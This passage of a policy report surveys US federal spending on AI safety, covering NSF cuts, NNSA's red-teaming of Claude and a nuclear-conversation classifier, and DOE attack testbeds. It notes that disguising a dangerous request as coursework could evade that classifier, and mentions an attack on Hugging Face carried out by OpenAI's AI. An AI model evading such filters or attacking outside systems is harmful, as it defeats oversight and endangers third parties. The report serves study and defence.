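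This figure is probably too high. CyberCorps scholarships are not safety research, and many later terminations affected education grants or Harvard as a whole. But the two dozen do not include every relevant grant, since Nextgov/FCW lists deepfake detection separately and gives no count for fairness research.

Grant Witness' *NSF Summary* provides a rough check with an early breakdown of 1,043 grants by the part of NSF that awarded them.

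| Part of NSF | Grants terminated | Value |
|---|---|---|
| STEM education | 417 | $322.7 million |
| Social, behavioral and economic sciences | 266 | $77.6 million |
| Engineering | 94 | $33.5 million |
| Computing | 85 | $44.6 million |
| All others | 181 | $137.9 million |

The computing directorate, which ran the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) program, had 8% of the terminated grants. Some of those were for widening access to computing careers, so the directorate's terminated grants on AI safety or fairness must make up less than 8%. Research on misinformation often falls under the social sciences, so the directorate's share does not include all of it.

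A reasonable estimate is therefore 25 to 100 grants, or roughly 1% to 6% of the total, most of them on misinformation. Some have since been reinstated. Robustness research was probably affected least, because the April statement contains no grounds for cutting it.

A better count would require reading every grant summary, and would still depend on judgment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimated how many of NSF's computing grants from fiscal years 2018 to 2022 supported interpretability, robustness, fairness or privacy, but describes its figures as approximations to be treated cautiously because so many grants were hard to classify. A keyword search would be worse, because the same word can have unrelated meanings. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* describes a terminated grant whose summary used the word "diversity" about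 cells.

### The budget requests and what Congress provided

Congress gave NSF $9.06 billion for fiscal year 2025. Trump requested about $3.9 billion for fiscal year 2026, a 57% cut, but Congress appropriated $8.75 billion, a 3% cut. For fiscal year 2027, he requested $3.96 billion, which would be a 55% cut. The House Science Committee was still examining that request in July 2026, when it published *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing.

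NSF estimated that under the 2027 budget request it could fund 7% of the proposals it received, down from 18%. The request includes $655.2 million for AI, about a sixth of NSF's budget. The administration would protect AI better than most subjects, but this amount is still below NSF's plan for 2025. The $655.2 million can't be compared with the $549.4 million that the National Science and Technology Council reports for 2025, because the two documents evidently count AI research differently. The briefing paper does not specify how much would go to safety.

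Congress cut the account that pays for NSF's staff and operations by 21%, from $448 million to $355 million. With fewer staff, NSF may take longer to review proposals.

The number of new grants also fell sharply while the overall budget held fairly steady. NSF made about 8,650 awards in fiscal year 2025, the fewest since 1985 and 24% below the average for the previous four years. AAU, an association of research universities, cites these figures from Grant Witness. Partway through fiscal year 2026, NSF had made 2,179 awards, compared with an average of 5,865 by the same point in fiscal years 2021 to 2024. AAU reports that NSF also appeared to be behind in spending.

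For AI safety, this slowdown may have mattered more than the terminations. It reduced the chance of funding for researchers who did not yet have a grant, including new researchers with good ideas for testing AI agents.

The White House also gained more influence over which projects NSF funds. In August 2025, Trump ordered agencies to have senior appointees review discretionary grants. In April 2026, he dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policy and approves its largest awards. Every seat was still vacant in July.

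### What NSF funded instead

When the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, NSF promised new AI institutes, shared tools for building language models, testbeds for AI systems and a larger national computing service. *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* gave no funding amounts, but NSF announced several within weeks.

The NSF and two corporate partners, Capital One and Intel, put $100 million into five AI institutes and a central hub. The institutes work on foundational AI and on its use in health, education, chemistry and materials science. The institute closest to safety research is led by Brown University and has about $20 million to develop trustworthy AI assistants, especially for mental health. This is useful safety research because a chatbot that talks to people in distress could do serious harm, but it covers only one kind of product.

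NSF also committed $75 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, to build open models for scientific discovery. Nvidia added $77 million. Safety researchers could benefit too, because with access to a model's parameters and training data they can look for the examples that caused an unwanted behavior, which they can't do with most commercial models.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers computing time, data and models that their universities could not afford. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024, under Biden's Executive Order 14110, and its first call was for projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including interpretability and resistance to attacks. In 2025, NSF sought an operator for a permanent version, offering up to $35 million over five years. Stone described the next phase as a way to "supercharge AI innovation" and did not mention safety.

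NSF's testbeds are meant to evaluate AI systems in real use "with transparency and rigor", so they should produce some evidence about safety. For example, a testbed for farm robots might show how often a robot fails to notice a person in tall crops, if the project measures this.

These initiatives total about $210 million, excluding the testbeds, for which Stone gave no budget. The Brown institute, the only one clearly devoted to making AI trustworthy, accounts for roughly a tenth of that. The share supporting safety research could be higher if safety researchers make heavy use of the open models and NAIRR. NSF is also a partner in AI Forge, which covers more of the technical questions that SLES left open, such as attacks on language models.

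## What do the Energy Department's laboratories contribute?

At the Energy Department's laboratories, people who know how nuclear weapons work can question an AI model without exposing what they know. The best-documented result is a filter for dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons, which the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) built with Anthropic. Other laboratory teams study how attackers could manipulate AI systems, especially those that help run power grids. Safety is only a small part of the Genesis Mission, the department's main AI program, which aims to speed up science.

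### Why the laboratories matter

The department's 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill in Congress. Many of those at the three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) have security clearances, so they can check a model's answers against secret facts about weapons. The results are also sensitive, because a record of which answers are correct is a partial guide to the subject, even if every answer came from public sources.

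The laboratories also have computers for public, sensitive and classified data. A laboratory with a large secure computer can run a company's model on site, without sending its questions to outside machines. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. OpenAI employees with clearances were to review some of the uses and advise on AI safety. The three weapons laboratories wanted the model mainly for research into subjects such as disease and cyberattacks on the power grid. A similar arrangement would suit a classified test. Los Alamos was already studying how biologists could use models such as GPT-4o safely.

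### Tests for nuclear and radiological risk

NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024, six months before President Biden's national security memorandum called for classified tests of this kind. Its staff red-teamed the models in a secure environment, looking for answers that could pose a nuclear or radiological risk, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

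Anthropic's public account of the work leaves out what the testers asked and what Claude answered. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, explains the usual reason for such secrecy in its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*. A publication on this subject could contain dangerous information or draw attention to it, so the forum releases material only after expert review. This is sensible, but it means outsiders don't know how dangerous Claude's answers were before Anthropic added a filter.

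### The classifier that NNSA built with Anthropic

Someone who asks Claude about uranium may be a student, a reactor engineer or, very rarely, a person who wants a bomb. Anthropic wanted a classifier that could tell these conversations apart, much as a spam filter sorts email. But NNSA couldn't show Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic describes how they got around this:

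1. NNSA wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of classification that let Anthropic see it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from examples that NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, some worrying and some harmless.
4. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts, and NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels.
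5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the test.

NNSA's specialists could tell Anthropic that a label was wrong without revealing classified reasons, and they never had to read real users' messages.

When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it reported that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and had not flagged any harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. The percentages would fit a test of 316 prompts, only 85 of them harmless, in which the classifier missed 12 of the 231 worrying ones.

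A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still get a perfect score on 85 harmless prompts more than 40% of the time, so a perfect score doesn't rule out a 1% error rate. That rate would matter because dangerous conversations are rare. If Claude's users had 10,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 10 dangerous ones, the classifier would flag about 100 of the harmless conversations and 9 or 10 of the dangerous ones. Roughly nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

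The test was also easier than real use. Anthropic acknowledged that its artificial prompts were clear examples and that real conversations were more complex. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used artificial prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If some prompts were used for both, the reported accuracy is too high.

Anthropic next tried the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. It wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, but a second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly labeled them harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is the best evidence that it works outside the original test, though their prompts were deliberately worrying. Someone who disguised a request as coursework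 would be harder to catch, and Anthropic has no simple way to count the dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

Heidy Khlaaf called Anthropic's promise "security theater". She has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her argument is a good reason to doubt that Claude could give anyone a finished design. But a model might still help someone find, understand and combine public information, and the classifier could help prevent that. NNSA's red-team results would show whether Khlaaf or Anthropic is closer to the truth.

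### The order to stop using Anthropic's technology

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The dispute put the partnership in doubt, although it did not concern the nuclear classifier. That March, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology".

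The department had a lot to review because, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), Claude was available throughout Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 employees, and at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Anthropic had also joined the Genesis Mission, in a partnership covering all 17 laboratories.

It is unclear whether NNSA still tests Claude. An agency can test a model without relying on it for other work, and CAISI continued to evaluate Anthropic's models after the order. The classifier runs on Anthropic's systems, so the company could keep using it without the government's help. But the indicators date from 2025, and without NNSA's specialists Anthropic would have trouble knowing when a more capable model required new indicators.

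### Security research at Oak Ridge

The Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee looks for weaknesses in AI systems that attackers could exploit. The laboratory created it to deal with threats that were "already present" as governments and companies adopted AI, according to the laboratory's *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research*. CAISER's researchers study systems ranging from small devices to software on the largest supercomputers.

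Finding weaknesses in AI systems usually takes a lot of specialist work. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* describes software that runs many attack scenarios at once on Frontier, the laboratory's largest supercomputer. This could help a great deal with attacks that succeed only occasionally. If an attack works once in 10,000 attempts, a person testing by hand will probably miss it, but a supercomputer can try 100,000 variations. The software will still miss kinds of attack that nobody thought to include.

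CAISER's work is closer to DARPA's robustness research than to research on AI systems that misbehave on their own. Its director, Edmon Begoli, says his team also tests models under extreme conditions, according to GovCIO's *Inside Oak Ridge National Lab’s Pioneer Approach to AI*. Those tests could reveal some failures that occur without an attacker.

### Livermore's testbeds for the power grid

In April 2026, Livermore and the department's cybersecurity office launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed for electric utilities and the companies that supply them. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) explains that users upload a model and run attacks on it. The results show how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak private data, and how it performs when something fails. For example, a utility choosing between two models that forecast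 electricity demand could feed both false temperature readings and see which forecast is further off.

Three months later, the same team released Stormbreaker, which tests language models and AI agents in simulated power systems. An agent's success depends on its instructions, its tools and the system it is working on, as well as on the model. According to Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), Stormbreaker offers two ways to study this:

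- **Configuration transfer.** The tester changes one thing, such as the agent's instructions, and measures the effect. If an agent finds an intruder in a substation's network with one set of instructions but not with a slightly different set, its operator shouldn't rely on it yet.
- **Limit discovery.** The tester makes a task harder until the agent fails. An agent might cope with one infected computer, then with five, and shut down the wrong equipment when there are ten.

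Limit discovery gives a utility better information than a single score, because an operator can keep the agent away from situations beyond its limit. Stormbreaker also closely resembles the tests DARPA requested for AI Forge, and Livermore released it before any AI Forge awards were announced. The department has described what both testbeds can do, but its announcements include no test results for a particular model.

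### What counts as an "AI testbed"?

The department has dedicated AI testbeds at seven laboratories, but much of the work on them concerns hardware. *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* lists research on faster chips, lower energy use and processors modeled on the brain. It also says department staff use testbeds to red-team models for risks involving cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, public safety, the economy and society. The page still refers to AISI, so some of these plans may be out of date.

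The two kinds of work are hard to separate on Sandia's Kingfisher, which has four Cerebras computers designed for training large AI models, with four more planned. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia deploys cutting-edge Cerebras CS-3 testbed for AI workloads*, a Sandia manager said the laboratory would use Kingfisher to develop "trusted AI models" on secure data from all three weapons laboratories. Khlaaf's objection would not apply to these models, because they would learn from weapons data and could leak it to someone without the right clearance. Research done on Kingfisher would count as safety work if it prevented such leaks, but not if it only made training faster.

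Argonne mainly contributes computing power. Researchers use its Aurora supercomputer to develop methods for training large AI models. These methods could make models more capable without making them safer.

### From FASST to the Genesis Mission

In July 2024, the department proposed Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), a plan to build AI systems for science, energy and national security at the laboratories. Senators introduced the Department of Energy AI Act the same month, but Congress did not pass it. The bill would have created a program across the department at $2.4 billion a year for five years. It would also have required the department to evaluate AI risks, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*.

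President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 through Executive Order 14363. In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), he compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The Energy Department leads the mission and aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The department is to connect the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data through a platform, train scientific models on the data, and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

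The order's security requirements mainly protect this platform. The Energy Secretary has to follow federal standards for classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. These standards could stop a spy from stealing a model, but they wouldn't catch an agent's mistakes in an experiment. Scientists will presumably check many results themselves, as they do now. That will become harder if agents produce results much faster than people can repeat the experiments.

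Genesis has provided some money for AI security, though the amount is hard to establish. In March 2026, the department offered $293 million for research on 26 challenges and named cybersecurity for AI-driven tools as part of that work. The department did not promise an equal split, which would give each challenge about $11 million.

Another project, Prometheus, is to receive $60 million over three years if Congress provides the money. Idaho National Laboratory leads it, with Oak Ridge, Argonne and Sandia among its partners. They will use AI to help design, license, build and operate nuclear reactors and to manage old nuclear documents. HiddenLayer (2026), an AI security company, announced that it would help protect the project's AI systems from attack but did not say how much of the $60 million would pay for that.

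In 2026, NNSA authorized its first cloud system for secret and restricted data, which it will use for the Genesis Mission, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, said the government could no longer set the pace in AI because industry invests so much more, and that a procurement cycle of five to seven years was too slow. Slow procurement is a problem for testing as well as for science, because a laboratory that takes a year to bring a model into a classified facility may finish testing it after the developer has replaced it.

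### A bill for compulsory evaluations

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted to give the department a much stronger role. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced on 29 September 2025, would require the Energy Secretary to establish an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days. Developers of advanced AI systems would have to take part.

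A developer could not release such a system commercially until it met the program's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Breaking the rules would cost at least $1 million a day. CAISI and the NSA have no comparable power.

The department's cleared staff and secure computers are good reasons to base nuclear and cyber tests there. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, says the program would also track risks to civil liberties and workers. The department's resources are less useful for that work, since weapons scientists have no special knowledge of, for example, whether hiring software treats older applicants unfairly.

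The department would also have a conflict of interest, because through Genesis it promotes AI and works with many of the companies whose models it would have to approve. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974, Congress split the commission and gave the regulatory work to a separate body. The Energy Department later took over the promotional work. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would again combine promotion and regulation in one agency, this time for AI.

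The Trump administration has rejected mandatory approval of AI models, and by June 2026 the bill had not moved past referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

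## How much federal money goes to AI safety research?

The US government publishes no total for AI safety research. Available figures support an estimate of $18 million to $460 million a year. The range is wide because agencies disclose the cost of only a few programs. Spending on research mainly about safety, robustness or evaluation is probably around $100 million, a little over 2% of federal spending on AI research. CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal year 2026, roughly a sixth of its British counterpart's budget.

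### Why no official total exists

The National Science and Technology Council divides federal computing research into 12 subjects, one of which is AI, and reports how much each agency spends on each subject. It lists six focus areas within AI but gives no amount for any of them. The closest one to safety research, "security and resilience of AI systems", combines work on interpretability and control with defenses against AI-driven cyberattacks, so even a figure for that area would not show spending on safety research alone.

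Agencies would also have trouble deciding what to count. A project to help a delivery robot avoid pedestrians could be AI, robotics or safety research, and the council currently has no reason to record it as safety research.

The council's widely quoted figure of $2.8 billion for fiscal year 2026 has two parts. The President requested $1,834.0 million for research mainly about AI, and $988.8 million for research in other subjects that involves AI, such as analyzing large sets of medical data. The table shows the sum of the two parts for each agency, in millions of dollars.

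| Agency | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 1,270.1 | 1,264.9 | 748.2 |
| NSF | 824.9 | 890.1 | 516.7 |
| Defense Department, except DARPA | 483.3 | 530.6 | 394.3 |
| Energy Department, except NNSA | 407.5 | 560.2 | 448.6 |
| DARPA | 322.3 | 323.9 | 241.8 |
| NNSA | 60.0 | 85.5 | 82.3 |
| NIST | 52.2 | 55.5 | 54.1 |
| All others | 491.0 | 480.6 | 336.8 |
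| Total | 3,911.3 | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 |

NSF's AI total of $890.1 million for 2025 consists of $549.4 million for research mainly about AI and $340.7 million for other research that involves it.

The 2026 column shows the President's request, which was a third less than the 2025 estimate. Congress mostly ignored the cuts he requested at several science agencies, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. So actual spending on AI research in 2026 was probably well above $2.8 billion, and the 2025 estimate is a better guide to it.

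### How the focus areas have changed

The council's six focus areas follow the nine strategies of the 2023 Strategic Plan quite closely.

| Strategy in 2023 | Focus area in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fundamental and responsible AI research | Next-generation AI research |
| People and AI working together | Human-AI collaboration to raise productivity |
| Ethical, legal and societal implications | No equivalent |
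| Safety and security | Security and resilience |
| Shared datasets and testing environments | Datasets, testbeds and training resources |
| Standards and benchmarks | Standards, benchmarks and evaluation |
| Workforce needs | No equivalent within AI |
| Public-private partnerships | Partnerships for US competitiveness |
| International collaboration | Partnerships for US competitiveness |

The council covers the workforce under a separate subject, so the main loss is the strategy on ethics and society. The nearest heading for research on unfair decisions by AI is now human-AI collaboration, which includes reducing "AI technology risks" but also protecting free speech and American values.

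Interpretability did better, since the council now names it explicitly under security. Agency officials who want to fund it can cite that line, though the line provides no money.

### A low estimate

The low estimate includes only programs that have a public dollar figure and whose stated purpose is safety, robustness or evaluation. Calculating a figure for fiscal year 2026 requires spreading each multi-year award over its length.

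| Program | Amount for 2026 | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's appropriation | $10.0 million | NIST spends all that Congress allowed |
| CAISI's federal loan | $5.0 million | Half of a $10 million loan covering 2025 and 2026 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first round | $1.7 million | $10.9 million, minus $5 million from philanthropy, over three and a half years |
| Kitware's contract for testing in DARPA's AIQ program | $1.2 million | $3.7 million over three years |
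| Total | $17.9 million | |

This total is almost certainly too low. It includes one AIQ contract but none of the program's other costs, and nothing for DARPA's other programs on robustness and assurance. It omits IARPA's BENGAL, AI Forge and the second round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems because no award totals are public. It also leaves out NSF's institutes for trustworthy AI because "trustworthy" covers much more than safety.

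One entry may be slightly too high, because CAISI spends some of its money on encouraging businesses to adopt AI.

### A high estimate

The high estimate adds AI security and testing, and fills the gaps with generous guesses.

| Entry | Amount | Fiscal year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $15.0 million | 2026 | Same as in the low estimate |
| Other AI research at NIST | $45.0 million | 2026 | All of it counts |
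| DARPA's AIQ, ANSR, SABER and CLARA | $84.0 million | Typical year | Each program costs $84 million over four years |
| AI Forge | $40.0 million | 2026 | Agencies set aside the whole announced sum in one year |
| NSF's AI grants | $54.9 million | 2025 | A tenth of its research mainly about AI concerns safety |
| IARPA's BENGAL | $10.0 million | 2026 | About half the yearly cost of a DARPA program |
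| Cybersecurity research involving AI, all agencies | $199.9 million | 2025 | All of it counts |
| AI security in the Genesis Mission | $11.3 million | 2026 | An equal share of $293 million for 26 challenges |
| Total | $460.1 million | | |

The DARPA figure is based on a comparison by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a science and technology policy think tank, which likens $84 million to the cost of a medium-sized DARPA project. The four-year length is also an assumption. At $84 million a year, the four programs would make up about a quarter of DARPA's 2025 AI spending, which is possible but rather high.

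The cybersecurity entry is the most doubtful because the council counts research on using AI to protect ordinary computers together with research on protecting AI itself. The largest part, $65.9 million, came from ARPA-H, a medical research agency that is probably more interested in protecting hospitals from hackers than in studying how language models fail.

### How far to trust the estimates

The high estimate is nearly 26 times the low one, so neither is much use for tracking changes from year to year. Much of the difference depends on two entries. The high estimate falls to about $310 million if only a quarter of the cybersecurity research protects AI systems, and to about $268 million if DARPA's programs also cost half as much as assumed.

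Replacing the single AIQ contract in the low estimate with the $84 million assumed for DARPA's four programs gives about $101 million, which is the basis for the guess of around $100 million. The true figure could easily be half or twice that, because most of the estimate comes from the assumed DARPA budgets.

Secret spending could push the total above even the high estimate. The NSA tests models for hacking ability, and NNSA has tested them for nuclear risks, but neither has published what this costs. People outside the government can't work out IARPA's budget because it is published only as part of a single figure for national intelligence, which was $78.1 billion in fiscal year 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*.

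Congress could get a much better answer by requiring agencies to report spending on each of the council's six focus areas. Officials would still disagree about how to classify individual projects, but they already make similar judgments when they estimate how much of their cybersecurity research involves AI.

### What NIST and CAISI received

The statement accompanying Public Law 119-74, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides at least $55 million for NIST's AI research in fiscal year 2026 and up to $10 million of NIST's funding for work through CAISI. President Trump signed the law on 23 January 2026, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. The House Science Committee gives the enacted amount for NIST's AI work as $56.0 million, which is consistent with the $55 million minimum.

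CAISI, formerly called AISI, received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over the same period, the White House assigned it seventeen tasks under the AI Action Plan, and the number of companies with testing agreements rose from two to five.

IFP's $15 million figure includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies improve their technology. The government made the loan before AISI became CAISI, for work that included building evaluation tools and testing models and their safeguards. IFP counts it because CAISI's current work is much the same.

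The loan covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Unless Congress or the Commerce Department replaces it, CAISI's operating budget will fall by a third in fiscal year 2027.

### How much does CAISI need?

IFP estimated what it would cost CAISI to carry out its tasks under the Action Plan. Its researchers talked to people at leading evaluation organizations, decided how many staff each task needed, and used the following method:

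1. They took a salary of $195,200, near the top of the normal federal pay scale, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other employment costs. Each employee then costs about $350,000 a year.
2. They added 10% for other overheads.
3. They added 10% of the resulting sum for contracts and grants, and 8% for computing.

A "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, but it could not help DARPA with interpretability research. An "equipped" CAISI, able to do everything in the plan, would cost $84 million. Calculating backward from these budgets, using the method that produced them, gives staffs of roughly 57 and 185 people.

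The largest part of the $84 million is $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, compared with $13.7 million for monitoring AI and running the evaluations. IFP expects the balance to shift, because a good test can stay in use for years and the people who built it can move on to running it. This may be optimistic, because models improve quickly and CAISI learns very little from a test that every new model passes.

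The 8% for computing may also be too low. CAISI increasingly tests agents on tasks with many steps and has to repeat each task, so computing costs could rise much faster than the number of staff.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, gave a similar figure at a hearing on 22 July 2026, telling Kratsios that CAISI would eventually need close to $100 million a year. He cited an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI, which OpenAI had disclosed that week. Kratsios agreed that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", mainly because companies pay much more for the experts it wants to hire. He hoped to attract them for temporary "tours of duty".

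On 25 June, the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give CAISI $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop reports that the vote was unanimous and that Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer instead reports that a House spending rule blocked such amendments before anyone formally introduced them.

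Even if the bill passes, CAISI can't spend the $20 million until Congress also passes an appropriation.

### The request for fiscal year 2027

In April 2026, Trump asked Congress to raise NIST's AI funding from $56.0 million to $73.0 million. Almost all of the increase, $16 million, would go to expanding CAISI's work, bringing its budget to $27 million. The request includes 34 new positions, which would cost about $12 million of that $16 million at IFP's rate of $350,000 each.

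The House Science Committee divides that increase into $11 million for evaluating American and foreign systems and $5 million for "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models". IFP instead gives $11 million as the existing budget, before the increase. Both accounts can be right, since the existing $11 million plus the $16 million increase makes the requested $27 million.

Congress had been asked for $5 million for CAISI to publish evaluations. In June, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, which meant it could no longer fully carry out that work.

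Trump's request would still give CAISI its first large increase, and it comes close to IFP's "limited" budget. IFP notes that the White House wrote the request before the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made AI-driven cyberattacks a more urgent problem. The request would also cut NIST's biotechnology work by $19 million, to $38 million. That could make CAISI's biology tests harder to carry out if its staff depend on NIST's biologists for advice.

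Congress had not settled the matter by late November 2026:

- The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill in May on a party-line vote, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. A summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats puts NIST's research funding at $725 million outside community projects, a cut of $119 million.
- The Senate Appropriations Committee published its draft on 12 November, according to McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026). In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee supports AI research at NIST as a way to make America more competitive.
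- Congress passed no regular spending bill before the fiscal year began on 1 October. A stopgap law lasts until 11 December and mostly keeps spending at 2026 levels, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*.
- In late November, the two parties still had to agree on overall spending limits, and the White House was preparing for another stopgap, as Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* shows.

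CAISI therefore probably started the year funded at the old rate of $10 million, with no loan. A stopgap also makes hiring difficult, because a manager can't safely offer someone a permanent job that depends on a budget increase Congress may reject.

The Commerce Department can fund CAISI without waiting for Congress. IFP suggests moving money from NIST's other laboratory work or using a departmental fund for one-time expenses. Other agencies could also pay CAISI to run tests for them or lend it staff, but IFP considers these contributions from other agencies too small to support even a limited CAISI.

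### How CAISI compares with the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. If Transformer used CAISI's $15 million budget for the comparison, the British institute has nearly $90 million a year, close to what IFP thinks CAISI needs. The British institute therefore has considerably more money per employee, which it could spend on computing or outside research.

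Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. Money may be part of the reason. But CAISI may have found weaknesses that the companies described without crediting the agency, or that the government wanted to keep secret.

The comparison also leaves out some American spending. CAISI can call on experts from the NSA, the Energy Department's laboratories and other agencies through TRAINS, and their salaries don't come out of CAISI's budget. The British institute also works with other agencies, so it is hard to tell how much this narrows the gap.

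Britain spends nearly six times as much as the United States on work similar to CAISI's, although most of the leading developers are American. This comparison is more useful than one based on share of the national budget. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's share, but that is a poor target for CAISI because testing a model for hacking ability costs about the same in either country, even though the federal government is much larger than the British government.
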